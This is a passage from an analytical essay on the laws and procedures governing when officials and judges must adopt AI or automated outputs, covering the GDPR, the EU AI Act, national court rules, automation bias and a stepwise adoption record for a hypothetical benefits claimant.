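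Berg's payroll records are not sensitive data in this sense, so under the Act a British agency could send her notice without an official's involvement, as long as the safeguards were in place. The Act would not permit the agency to omit those safeguards by having caseworkers sign notices unread and claiming that they were meaningfully involved.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, explains the test for human involvement in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Someone should review each decision while they can still affect it, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. They need training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human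 involvement. Designing the system or entering data doesn't count as involvement. Organisations should also record how the person was involved.

In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This is meaningful involvement. A caseworker who reads Berg's payroll lines and the phone note before deciding is in a similar position, but a caseworker of any seniority who signs the finished letter without opening the file is not.

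The guidance is less clear about fixed rules. It says that a system makes no decision when it applies a simple rule set by a human, such as a shop's terminal that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. An agency might argue that reducing a benefit by 50 cents per euro is such a rule, which is plausible for the arithmetic alone. But if a programmer has also written the instruction "count every payment as income", the agency could say that a human had already decided how to treat Berg's travel refunds, even though nobody had considered travel refunds. The system probably still makes a decision in that case, because it evaluates her personal data and the result fixes what she owes. The draft lists automated assessments of benefit entitlement that rest on profiling as an example of a solely automated decision, but it doesn't discuss a coded rule of this kind.

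The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* applies a much weaker test to the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them. If an officer could have intervened but never looked, the decision would pass this test but fail the ordinary one. The ordinary test applies to police forces and other law enforcement bodies, but the safeguards cover only decisions with adverse effects. These bodies may also omit the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

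The definition of meaningful human involvement could change, because a minister may make regulations, which Parliament must approve, stating that particular kinds of case do or do not have it. The ICO must also prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the finished code into account, unlike ordinary guidance. More detail would help, since the ICO (2026) reports evidence in a draft impact assessment that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

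### Rules that reserve judging to judges

Data protection law applies to any organisation that handles personal data, and its requirements depend on how a decision affects the person, whereas rules for courts are based on the judge's office. Under most of these court rules, an AI output that a judge has not adopted is only reference material, no matter how accurate it is or how small the dispute.

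According to Recital 61 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, AI may support judges but not replace them, and the final decision must remain a human activity. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but imposes no duty by itself. Point 8 of Annex III classifies systems as high-risk if judicial authorities are meant to use them to research and interpret facts and the law, or to apply the law to a particular set of facts. This classification creates binding obligations for those who supply and use the system, including requirements for the people who oversee it. No provision in the Act makes a judgment void because a machine wrote it.

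Recital 61 excludes purely ancillary work, such as removing names from judgments before publication, from the high-risk classification. Under Article 6, a tool is also not high-risk if its supplier shows that it performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. This gives suppliers a reason to describe their products as preparatory, much as SCHUFA described its scores. Point 5 of the same annex extends the classification beyond the courts to systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits.

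These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For the uses in Annex III, the obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They were delayed partly because technical standards were missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had so far published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

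Italy's own legislation goes further. Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, on assessing facts and evidence, and on issuing rulings. The list covers the steps that lead to a ruling as well as the ruling itself. A judge who let the system classify a payment and decided only whether to sign would have kept only the last of these decisions. The Italian text is therefore closer to stepwise adoption than to final sign-off, although it doesn't require a separate record of each step. Under Article 14, AI may only support the work of officials in public administration, and the human decision-maker remains solely responsible for the outcome. Someone in Anna Berg's position in Italy could rely on that article. Neither article includes a penalty for breaking it.

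China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in opinions issued to the country's courts in December 2022. AI may not decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Its results serve only as a reference, judges bear the responsibility, and users may stop using a tool at any time. The opinions also encourage courts to use AI to draft legal documents and to warn when a planned ruling deviates from those in similar cases. Such warnings may catch mistakes and make judgments more consistent. But a judge who has to explain each deviation to a supervisor may find it easier to follow the AI, even if its output is formally only a reference.

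In Brazil, the National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, regulates generative AI in its Resolution 615 of 2025. A judge may use it as an aid but not as an autonomous decision-maker, and must guide, interpret, check and revise what it produces. Using it to draft supporting text is low-risk if the judge gives the instructions, especially on the merits, supervises the drafting and produces the final version. Systems that reach conclusions about how the law applies to specific facts are high-risk. Judges may choose whether to mention in a decision that AI helped to write it, but the court's internal system must record the use automatically, so an auditor can check it even if the parties never learn of it.

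The High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a stricter policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. Judges there may not use AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment under any circumstances. Read literally, a judge who adopted an AI-proposed finding after examining it carefully and agreeing with it would still breach the policy. The policy allows approved tools for permitted tasks under human supervision, and courts must keep an audit of every use. Violations can lead to disciplinary action. Quebec's 2026 guidelines are also stricter than an advisory-only rule, since they bar AI from drafting reasons.

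The strict and permissive rules differ on whether writing is part of judging. If a judge decides before writing, help with the wording is like help from a clerk. But a system that supplies fluent reasons removes a check on the decision if judges discover while writing that an argument doesn't work. Brazil's condition that the judge instruct the system on the merits is meant to keep deciding separate from writing. That works only if the judge forms a view before seeing the draft, and a log of AI use may not show whether this happened.

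Most of these rules focus on the judge's conduct and leave ordinary appeals law to determine whether the judgment stands. A judge's use of AI can still lead to an annulment. In 2025, an appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a criminal conviction after finding that the judge had used AI to write part of the judgment.

### Laws that let an output take effect without an official

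Australia has used deeming rules for decades. Section 6A of its Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the Secretary, the head of the responsible department, to arrange for computer programs to make any decision the Secretary may make under social security law, and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 does the same for many of the minister's immigration decisions. Under these rules, no official needs to adopt the program's output, because it has the force of an official decision from the start.

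Britain has a similar rule. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make a decision assigned to the minister if one of the minister's officers is responsible for operating the computer. That officer need not know anything about the case.

Without a deeming rule, a person could argue that a computer-generated notice was void because nobody with the power to decide had decided anything. The rule also gives the claimant an office to appeal against, so they can challenge the decision like any other. But it settles only whose decision it is, and does not make an unlawful decision lawful. In 2019, for example, the Australian government conceded in court that it had lacked a proper basis for a debt raised under its "Robodebt" scheme, which estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income.

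The output is also attributable only in a formal legal sense. If section 6A applied to Berg, her notice would legally be the Secretary's decision, but the Secretary would never have heard of her and could not say why travel refunds counted as income. Under section 495B of the Australian immigration rules, the minister can substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant if the program was not working correctly. This doesn't help someone whose case the program handled as designed, but on a wrong reading of the law.

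Germany permits full automation within narrower limits. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between outcomes. It has a margin of assessment when courts largely accept its judgment on how a vague legal term applies, as in grading an examination. Section 35a doesn't itself authorise any particular automated decision but requires another legal provision to do so, which fits the GDPR's exception for decisions that national law allows.

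In Berg's six steps, section 35a would rule out automating the waiver, because the agency "may" forgive a debt that causes hardship and so has discretion. It would not necessarily rule out automating the classification of her travel refunds. The classification is difficult, but it is a bound decision because the agency has no choice about the answer, and a court can review it in full. The rule therefore depends on whether the agency has discretion, not on how hard the decision is. Berg could lose €600 through an error in a step that is bound under German law.

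German benefits cases fall under a parallel rule, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code. It allows full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. Both rules come with a duty to consider relevant facts that the person has supplied and that the automated procedure would miss. The note of Berg's phone call records such a fact. A lawful system would therefore need to find the note and pass the file to an official, which a program that reads only database fields would not do.

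Germany also relaxes the formalities that make a decision traceable to a person. A written act normally carries the signature or name of the head of the authority or someone acting for them, but an act issued with the help of automatic equipment may omit both. It may also omit the reasons if the circumstances don't call for them. These exceptions save effort on routine notices that involve no human judgment. They would be poorly suited to a system that classifies contested payments, where the person affected most needs to know who decided and why.

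### The rules compared

The table covers the main rules. "Not addressed" means the rule itself neither permits nor forbids AI drafting, though other law may do so.

| Rule | May AI draft reasons? | Who must decide? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not addressed | A human with real influence, unless a contract, a law or consent permits automation | Fines, though states may exempt public bodies, and compensation |
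| UK, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* | Not addressed | In most cases a system may decide, if the safeguards are in place | Regulatory action, including fines, and compensation |
| EU AI Act, Annex III point 8 | Yes, under the high-risk rules from December 2027 | A human judge, according to recital 61 | Fines for breaking the system obligations, with states deciding how far these apply to public bodies |
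| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 15 | Not addressed | The judge, on law, facts, evidence and the ruling | No penalty in the article; general law applies |
| China, 2022 opinions | Yes, as assistance | The judge | No specific penalty; the judge bears responsibility |
| Brazil, Resolution 615/2025 | Yes, on the judge's instructions and with revision | The judge | The judge remains fully responsible, and internal records allow an audit |
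| Kerala, 2025 policy | No, where the text contains findings or orders | The judge | Disciplinary action |
| Australia, sections 6A and 495A | Not addressed | No human need decide; the law attributes the output to the Secretary or minister | Automation is no breach, but the person can challenge the result |
| Germany, section 35a | Not addressed, though automated acts sometimes need no reasons | An official, if there is discretion, a margin of assessment or no authorising provision | The act is unlawful, and a court may annul it |

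## Who is qualified to adopt an output?

An official is qualified to adopt an output if they have the legal power to decide, know the law and the file, understand the errors the system tends to make, are free to disagree with it, and have enough time to review the case. No statute lists these five requirements together, and court rules mostly name an office, such as the judge, without describing what its holder must be able to do. An official must meet all five, because none makes up for the lack of another. For example, an agency's best data scientist may know exactly how the system misreads payroll files but has no power to demand money from Anna Berg.

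### Five tests in the benefits case

An official's legal power can depend on the step and the amount. Suppose the agency's internal rules let any caseworker reclaim up to €1,000 but reserve larger debts and all waivers for a team leader. A caseworker could then adopt a proposed debt of €200 but not one of €1,200. If the agency assigns files by the system's figure, an unreviewed output also determines which official gets the file. A file with a true debt of €1,200 and a proposed debt of €600 would go to a caseworker, who has no power to decide it.

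In this case, knowing the law means knowing how the statute defines income, how earlier decisions treated refunds, and what counts as reporting a change. Knowing the file means having read the payroll lines and the note of Berg's phone call. A lawyer who sees only the system's summary may never learn about the call, and a clerk who has read the note may not realise that it could cut the debt from €600 to €200.

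An official can understand the system without knowing how the model works internally. For Berg's file, it would be enough to know that the program treats monthly totals as wages, searches only database fields for reports of income, and tends to answer even when a fact is missing. An official who knows that it mishandles refunds has a reason to open the payroll lines. A general accuracy figure is less useful, because even if the system is right 97% of the time, the official can't tell from that figure whether Berg's file is among the other 3%.

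Independence is doubtful wherever agreeing is safer or easier than disagreeing. The caseworkers who may have to justify every departure from Avola's recommendation might not be independent, however well their employer trains them. Berg's caseworker might also have a monthly recovery target, which would be a reason to prefer a debt of €1,200 to one of €200. Judges usually have legal protection against such pressure, while a caseworker on a short contract may have very little.

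Whether someone is qualified also depends on how much time they have. Suppose a careful review of Berg's file takes 25 minutes. A caseworker with 60 files in a working day of seven and a half hours has 7.5 minutes for each, and so isn't qualified to adopt this output that day. With 18 files, the same person would have 25 minutes for each and might be qualified. A certificate describes only the person, so it can't establish whether their workload leaves enough time.

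### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 14(4), the supplier must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the contractual penalties that courts will enforce, stresses that the article requires a human who can override the system, and that having a human present is not enough.

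Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation itself to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Under paragraph 3, the organisation remains free to organise its own resources for this purpose.

Competence and training cover knowledge of the system, and in a benefits agency they should cover benefits law too. Authority must at least include permission to override an output, but a caseworker's legal power to reclaim money comes from the benefits statute, not from the AI Act. The paragraph mentions neither time nor independence. A court could read both into "support" and "authority", since an overseer with 7.5 minutes for a 25-minute task seems to lack the necessary support. These duties apply from December 2027 for systems like the one in Berg's case.

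Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, such as by comparing faces on camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer misses one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in a hundred, but the rate stays at one in ten if the second reviewer simply trusts the first.

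EU or national lawmakers can waive the second reviewer in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained, if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The two-person rule doesn't cover benefits decisions, so a single overseer would be enough for Berg's notice.

### What the duty about automation bias can achieve

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU rule that explicitly names a cognitive bias. They doubt that the Act's rule on automation bias properly addresses its causes, because the rule binds suppliers, who control only some of them. A supplier designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the bias also depends on workload, training, tiredness, the difficulty of the task and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The organisation where the overseers work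 controls most of these other factors, so Laux and Ruschemeier read a matching duty for that organisation into Article 26(2), although that paragraph doesn't mention the bias. They call this reading plausible, but courts don't have to accept it.

Laux and Ruschemeier think that a supplier would not comply with Article 14 just by adding a line to the manual that warns users about over-reliance. The article requires effective oversight, so in their view a measure has to actually make people aware of over-reliance. They also object that the wording is too narrow, because some measures reduce over-reliance without making anyone more aware of it. Cutting a caseworker's load from 60 files to 18 could be one of them.

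Enforcement is harder still. If Berg's caseworker approves the €1,200, that single approval doesn't show whether the caseworker deferred to the system or thought about the refunds and got the law wrong. Psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the organisation told its overseers and check time stamps for signs of inattention. An expert would also need to know what the unbiased decision would have been, but only another legal procedure can establish whether a legal decision was correct.

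The duty is also one-sided, because the Act mentions the danger of following a wrong output but not the danger of rejecting a correct one. Suppliers therefore have some reason to design systems that encourage rejection. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this omission may reflect a choice to tolerate human error in order to preserve human autonomy. Such errors would sometimes harm the claimant. If the system rightly recommended waiving Berg's €200 and a distrustful caseworker refused, Berg would have to repay money that the agency should have let her keep.

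The duty can give organisations a reason to train people and give courts something to examine, but it doesn't make review meaningful by itself. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an organisation could satisfy both articles of the AI Act and still take an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, if the output largely determined the result as in the SCHUFA case. They want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, so that the required measures change with the evidence.

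### Why judges may be unable to oversee a system alone

Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, finds that overseeing a high-risk system is too big a task for judges alone, even though they might seem to pass the five tests more easily than anyone. They have the power to decide, they know the law, and their office protects them from most pressure. Banks considers judges who review each output and decide whether to override, disregard or defer to it, and assesses the professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases they bring to this role.

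The biases at issue include selective adherence, the tendency to follow a system's advice when it fits what one already believes. A judge who expects benefit claimants to hide income might readily accept a finding that Berg breached her duty to report, but question a proposal to excuse her. Such a judge would often disagree with the system and so look independent in the statistics, and a warning about automation bias would not address the problem.

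Even careful judges can be inconsistent with one another. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, which describes Banks's doctoral project, points out that judges may use their discretion differently when they oversee a system. One judge might count Berg's travel refunds as income while another excludes them. Litigants would then lose consistency, which was one of the reasons for using the system.

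A single judge also sees too few cases to notice some defects. Suppose a system misreads a certain type of payment in one case out of 200. A judge who decides 300 such cases a year would see the error once or twice, and could easily take it for an isolated mistake. An office that monitors 30,000 cases would see it about 150 times. Under Article 14, overseers are expected to detect such anomalies as well as assess individual outputs. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) criticises the Act for presuming that people have "almost superhuman capacities".

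Banks wants to keep judges involved, but in a different way that would meet the Act's requirements and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably. Her other work suggests sharing the task of oversight. Her University of Amsterdam profile page, *I.M. (Isabella) Banks*, lists a 2025 conference paper, "Humans-around-the-loop", which takes a "relational approach" to oversight. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) argues for moving responsibility from individual judges, who may lack full control over the systems, to dedicated oversight bodies that combine human design with human review.

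Such a body could do part of the third test for judges. It would find out how often a system misclassifies refunds and tell the judges, who would still decide for themselves whether Berg's refunds count. If it also advised them how to rule, it would put a new kind of pressure on them.

### Experience and "appropriately qualified staff"

Schlegel's point that experience matters applies especially to AI-drafted judicial opinions, where people often assume that any human's approval makes the draft safe. In *The tool followed my instructions*, Schlegel writes that an experienced law clerk can see "the question behind the question" without waiting for another prompt. AI output therefore needs human judgment, not just a check for invented citations or bad grammar.

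In Berg's case, the system checks whether the database contains a report of higher income. An inexperienced reviewer can confirm that it doesn't, but an experienced one is more likely to ask whether Berg told the agency another way, and whether mentioning extra hours counts as reporting extra pay. Such questions need what Thomson Reuters, summarising Schlegel's framework, calls "the right person at the right decision points". Stepwise adoption fits that requirement better than one signature at the end.

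However, legal experience does not give a reviewer experience with software, and it may even mislead them. A well-organised draft from a clerk is usually a sign of care, but a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. In *AI in Chambers*, a guide for judges, Schlegel (2025) wishes that every court had a technologist on its staff. Courts without one have to rely on judges to discover the typical errors themselves.

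When a user complains that a platform wrongly removed a post, Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise the decision. According to Verfassungsblog, the original removal may be fully automated, so a human becomes involved only afterwards. The Act doesn't define the phrase, although very large platforms must publish information about their moderators' qualifications, language skills and training. The word "appropriately" sensibly lets the standard vary with the task, since judging a joke requires knowing the language and judging Berg's phone call requires knowing benefits law. It also lets each platform decide first how qualified its staff must be.

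### Losing skill by no longer drafting

Much of an official's experience comes from doing the work that these systems take over. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion warning that people working with AI "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". The warning is not in the final text of the Act.

The danger differs for experienced and new staff. A caseworker who has drafted decisions for years has looked up the definition of income, applied it to odd payments and explained the result in writing. After several years of only reviewing drafts, they may become slower to notice when a draft has missed a question. A newcomer who starts with finished drafts may never learn to ask that question. The agency might not see the effect until the older staff retire, and replacing them could take a long time, judging by the Californian claims processor's 17 years.

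This loss is not inevitable. Officials probably learn little from drafting their hundredth routine letter, and a system that handles such letters could leave them more time for difficult files. Newcomers may also see a greater variety of cases by reviewing than by drafting. The risk seems greatest when the system proposes the classification and the reasons, because officials practise legal judgment by working these out.

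An agency could help officials stay in practice by having them decide one file in ten without the system. If unaided work takes 60 minutes and review takes 25, the average time per file rises by 14%, from 25 minutes to 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 60 = 28.5 minutes. The agency could then run the system on the same files and compare the results, which might reveal errors that its reviewers usually miss.

### Can an agency test and renew qualification?

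Organisations often have little evidence that their overseers are competent. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that training records show that someone followed a procedure but are a poor proxy for the ability to override. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* suggests that people may trust AI more if they believe that human oversight can prevent bad outcomes, so Berg might not appeal against a notice that mentions a caseworker's review, even if there is little evidence that the caseworker is competent.

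A more direct test is whether officials catch mistakes. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends a "forced error" mode in which a system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The supplier builds the mode, and the organisation uses it in training and before the system goes live. It must not be used in live operation, where it could cause real errors. In one of the agency's examples, a system for granting aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot and correct the error. Berg's agency could test its officials with a file in which the system wrongly counts a travel refund as income.

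The number of planted errors matters. An official who misses a fifth of wrong proposals would still catch all the errors in a five-error test about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. With 20 errors, the chance of a perfect score falls to about 1%. The test also needs correct proposals, because otherwise an official who rejects everything would pass. Even a good test probably overstates performance, since people tend to pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

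Planted errors work best when the right answer is clear, and legal questions often don't have a clear answer. Examiners could disagree about whether Berg's call was a valid report, but they can still assess whether an official noticed the note and can defend a conclusion about it. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, written for London's councils, similarly requires that there always be a human who can control the process, explain why something happened and respond directly to residents.

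The five requirements need different evidence, and they expire at different times.

| Requirement | Possible evidence | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A written delegation that covers the step and the amount | When posts or delegation rules change |
| Law and file | Reasoned decisions on sample files, made without the system | When the law changes, and at fixed intervals |
| The system's errors | Planted errors caught, and correct proposals accepted | With each new version of the system |
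| Independence | How managers treat officials who disagree with the system | When targets or appraisal rules change |
| Time | Minutes available per file, compared with minutes needed | When the caseload changes |

AESIA also advises organisations to follow training with an evaluation. In a medical example, it calls for special attention to training whenever the supplier changes the data or the model. An official who learned that the old version ignored phone notes may look for the wrong error in the new one.

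It is less clear who should do the testing. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) argues that organisations should set qualifications and performance standards for their human reviewers, and include the reviewers in the data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis the GDPR requires for such systems. An organisation's data protection officer, who is supposed to be independent, could monitor this. Levitina notes that the GDPR currently sets no quality requirements for human reviewers, and that the person affected has no influence over the quality of the review.

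An agency knows its own law and caseload, but it also benefits when reviewers approve files quickly. The supplier probably knows the system's errors best, but it has a product to defend. An outside examiner could run the planted-error tests with fewer conflicts of interest, and the agency could test knowledge of benefits law. Courts need a different arrangement, because a ministry that could disqualify judges for failing a software test would gain influence over who hears cases. The judiciary would have to run its own tests, preferably on simulated files, since AlgoSoc warns that experiments in real cases can harm litigants.

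## What must an official do to adopt an output?

To adopt an output, an official should decide each legally operative step on the record, with the evidence in view, and then sign the exact text that will take effect. Existing rules rarely go into this much detail. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that the official rules and guidance on AI for New York's courts and lawyers converge on one sequence: understand the tools, verify what they produce, then review and certify the document before filing it. The rules and guidance don't explain how to carry out these steps.

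A designer could turn such instructions into a procedure with seven parts.

1. Divide the case into its operative steps. Someone who knows the statute has to write this list, because nobody will be asked to decide a step that is missing from it. Without a separate step for classifying income, the treatment of Anna Berg's travel refunds would disappear into the calculation of her debt.
2. Block legal effect by default. The systems that send letters and move money should act only on a signed decision, so that nothing happens if the official does nothing. A notice that goes out automatically unless someone objects within five days reverses this default.
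3. Show the evidence next to the output, including any evidence against it.
4. Make the official accept, change or reject each output, with no option selected in advance. An accepted output becomes the decision, and so does the official's edited version of a changed one. Rejection leaves the question open, so the official must then decide it or ask for more information.
5. Require reasons in the official's own words wherever a step involves judgment.
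6. Bind a named signature to the exact version. Software can calculate a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character, and store it with the signature.
7. Keep the system's original output for every step, together with the data and the version of the system that produced it. Otherwise nobody can tell later what the official changed.

The second part disadvantages claimants who are waiting for money. Berg loses nothing if a demand for repayment arrives late, but a delay could leave a new applicant unable to pay the rent. An agency could send overdue files to a supervisor, which speeds up the decision without letting the output take effect by itself.

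### Showing the evidence with the output

An official can do little with a result that comes without details. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in 2019, the alarm system sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without specifying exactly where. A guard climbed to the wrong attic, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, list the incomplete message among several causes, along with poor training and a lack of support. Berg's caseworker has a similar problem when the screen shows only "Debt: €1,200".

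The EDPS recommends that a system supply a confidence score and a clear rationale with its output. A score for the whole case could mislead. The system might report 98% confidence that Berg's employer paid her €900, but that score doesn't measure whether travel refunds count as income. Each step therefore needs its own score, and for a disputed question of law, showing the official the competing provisions may be more useful than a percentage. The EDPS also wants a welfare system to alert an official, and hand over the case if necessary, when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, as they do at the start of Berg's case.

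The display should also show where the system made a choice. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, interviewed 22 legal professionals and showed them prototypes of "AI-resilient" tools, which let users notice when the AI has made a consequential choice and give them enough context to judge it. One prototype helps people skim by fading less important words, whereas most tools would summarize the text. A summary of Berg's file might omit the phone call about extra hours, but fading would leave it on the page. The study recorded lawyers' views of the tools but did not measure whether using them would reduce mistakes.

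The entry "Income: €900" contains a legal choice, though it looks like a fact. Writing "Paid: €900. Counted as income: €900, including €200 marked as travel refunds" makes the choice visible and takes only a few more words.

### The record in Berg's case

Suppose Berg's file goes to Jonas Keller, a team leader with the power to grant waivers. The system can now read the phone note, but it still treats every payment as income. After stepwise adoption, the record looks like this.

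| Step | System's output | Keller's action | Decision | Keller's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establish income | €900 a month for six months: €700 wages, €200 travel refunds | Accepted | As proposed | None required |
| Classify it | All €900 is income | Changed | Only the €700 is income | "The €200 repaid fares she had already paid for. It left her no better off." |
| Find a breach | Two months, ending with the phone call | Accepted | As proposed | "She told us about the extra hours. We could have asked what they paid." |
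| Compute the debt | (700 − 500) × 0.5 × 2 = €200 | Accepted | €200 | None required |
| Decide on a waiver | Refuse, because she can afford €20 a month | Rejected | Waive the €200 | "She is two months behind with her rent, and the summary left that out." |
| Issue the notice | Letter stating the €200 debt and the waiver | Accepted | As proposed | Taken from the steps above |

The file also holds the time of each action, the documents on screen, the system's version and the hash of the letter Keller signed.

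If Keller had accepted the proposed classification, the debt would have been (900 − 500) × 0.5 × 2 = €400. He changed one of the figures in the calculation, then accepted the arithmetic as it stood. For the waiver, he had to reject the proposed refusal and also make the opposite decision himself, because rejecting the refusal did not grant Berg anything.

The software has to track how later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose that, before the letter goes out, a payslip arrives showing that €50 of the monthly "travel refund" was a bonus. Berg's countable income rises to €750 and the debt to €250. The system should then reopen every step except the finding of a breach, which depends only on what Berg reported and when. If it just replaced the figure in the letter, Keller's name would appear under a sum he had never considered.

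The record makes each finding attributable, but it can't prove that Keller read the payroll lines before accepting them. Experiments are needed to test whether officials who work this way check more.

### Why the reasons should be the official's own

A language model could write Keller's reasons more elegantly than he does, but something might be lost if it did. In *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish three ways in which the work of producing a text can matter, apart from the words it produces. The work can be evidence of something readers can't see, as when a written judgment indicates that the judge considered the parties' arguments. It can lead to something valuable, since having to explain a decision makes a judge deliberate. It can also help give the text its status, as following the required procedure does for a statute or a will.

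All three could apply to Keller's note on the travel refunds. If the system writes the note and he approves it, the note is weaker evidence that he thought about the refunds. He may also skip the thinking he would have done if he had written it himself. The note may also lose its legal status, depending on what the law requires.

A dispute about the American president's signature shows why it matters which of these functions a signature serves. In 2011, while abroad, Barack Obama authorised the signing of a bill by autopen, a machine that reproduces signatures. A machine can write the signature if it only authenticates a decision the president has already made, but not if signing by hand is itself part of how a bill becomes law. The White House relied on a 2005 legal opinion that took the first view, under which a president may delegate writing the signature but not deciding to sign. By the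 same logic, software may attach Keller's name to the letter once he has decided.

A rule that officials must write in their own words doesn't guarantee that they will. Keller could paste in a chatbot's answer, and Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour point out that the mere availability of AI weakens a text as evidence, even if its author never used it. Swoopes and colleagues demonstrated a prototype that disables copying and pasting to prevent plagiarism. An agency could do the same, although a determined official could retype the answer. A supervisor could also question officials about a random sample of their decisions. This would produce evidence of understanding, but it wouldn't replace the thinking they should have done before deciding, much as an oral exam can test students without making them construct an argument on paper.

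Someone who cares only about the finished text may see no loss here, and Berg might well prefer a clear letter to Keller's blunt sentences. To give her one, the agency can keep his sentences in the file and have the system expand them into a letter, which he then checks against what he wrote.

### What a formality does, and what a click does

Contract law offers an older explanation of why the law requires signatures and similar acts. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return (consideration), but traditionally even a peppercorn could be enough. In "Consideration and Form" (1941), the legal scholar Lon Fuller argued that this rule works partly as a formality, like a seal on a document. Kennedy's *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* (2000) summarises the three functions that Fuller thought formalities serve.

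- The evidentiary function is to provide good evidence of what the parties agreed.
- The cautionary function is to make people think carefully before they commit themselves.
- The channelling function is to draw a clear line between promises that courts will enforce and promises they won't, so that people can plan around it.

A formality also has a sanction, because a promise made without the required form has no legal force, however clear the parties' intentions were. The same rule applies to an official's decision when a system blocks its legal effect until the official signs.

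In a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, Fuller explains that people often promise gifts on impulse. This is an objection to how they make the promise, not to its content, and a ceremony can remove it. The analogy to officials is weaker because caution in signing a contract mostly protects the person who signs. If Keller signs in haste, the harm falls on Berg, so Keller has less reason of his own to slow down and the formality must do more to make him.

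A click on "Approve" performs the three functions unequally. It can mark legal effect clearly if the button instead reads "Issue this decision" and nothing else on the screen has legal effect. It provides only partial evidence, because a login and a time stamp indicate that someone using Keller's account clicked at 10:42, but not what that person had read.

Caution is probably the purpose of a signature that a click serves least. *Bound* (Emens 2025) cites an unpublished experiment by Monika Leszczyńska, who found that signing by hand induced more caution than clicking "OK" or typing one's name. Typing a four-digit PIN worked about as well as signing by hand, so an agency could require a PIN before each notice at almost no cost. However, the experiment concerned contracts, and an official who enters the same PIN 60 times a day may soon do so without thinking.

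A click can be a full legal signature. *Signing Initiative Petitions Online* quotes a 1999 California statute under which an electronic signature can be any "electronic sound, symbol or process" that a person executes or adopts with the intent to sign. A designer who asks only whether the click is valid will therefore overlook whether the official signs with caution.

Fuller also asked whether the situation already serves the formality's purpose. Kennedy's example is written guarantees between businesses, where the setting already provides evidence and caution. Keller was in such a situation when he changed the classification, because he had to choose another category and explain it. Nothing comparable slows him down when he accepts a proposal. By Fuller's reasoning, an adoption procedure should require more formality for agreeing with the system than for disagreeing with it.

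### Three classes of human involvement

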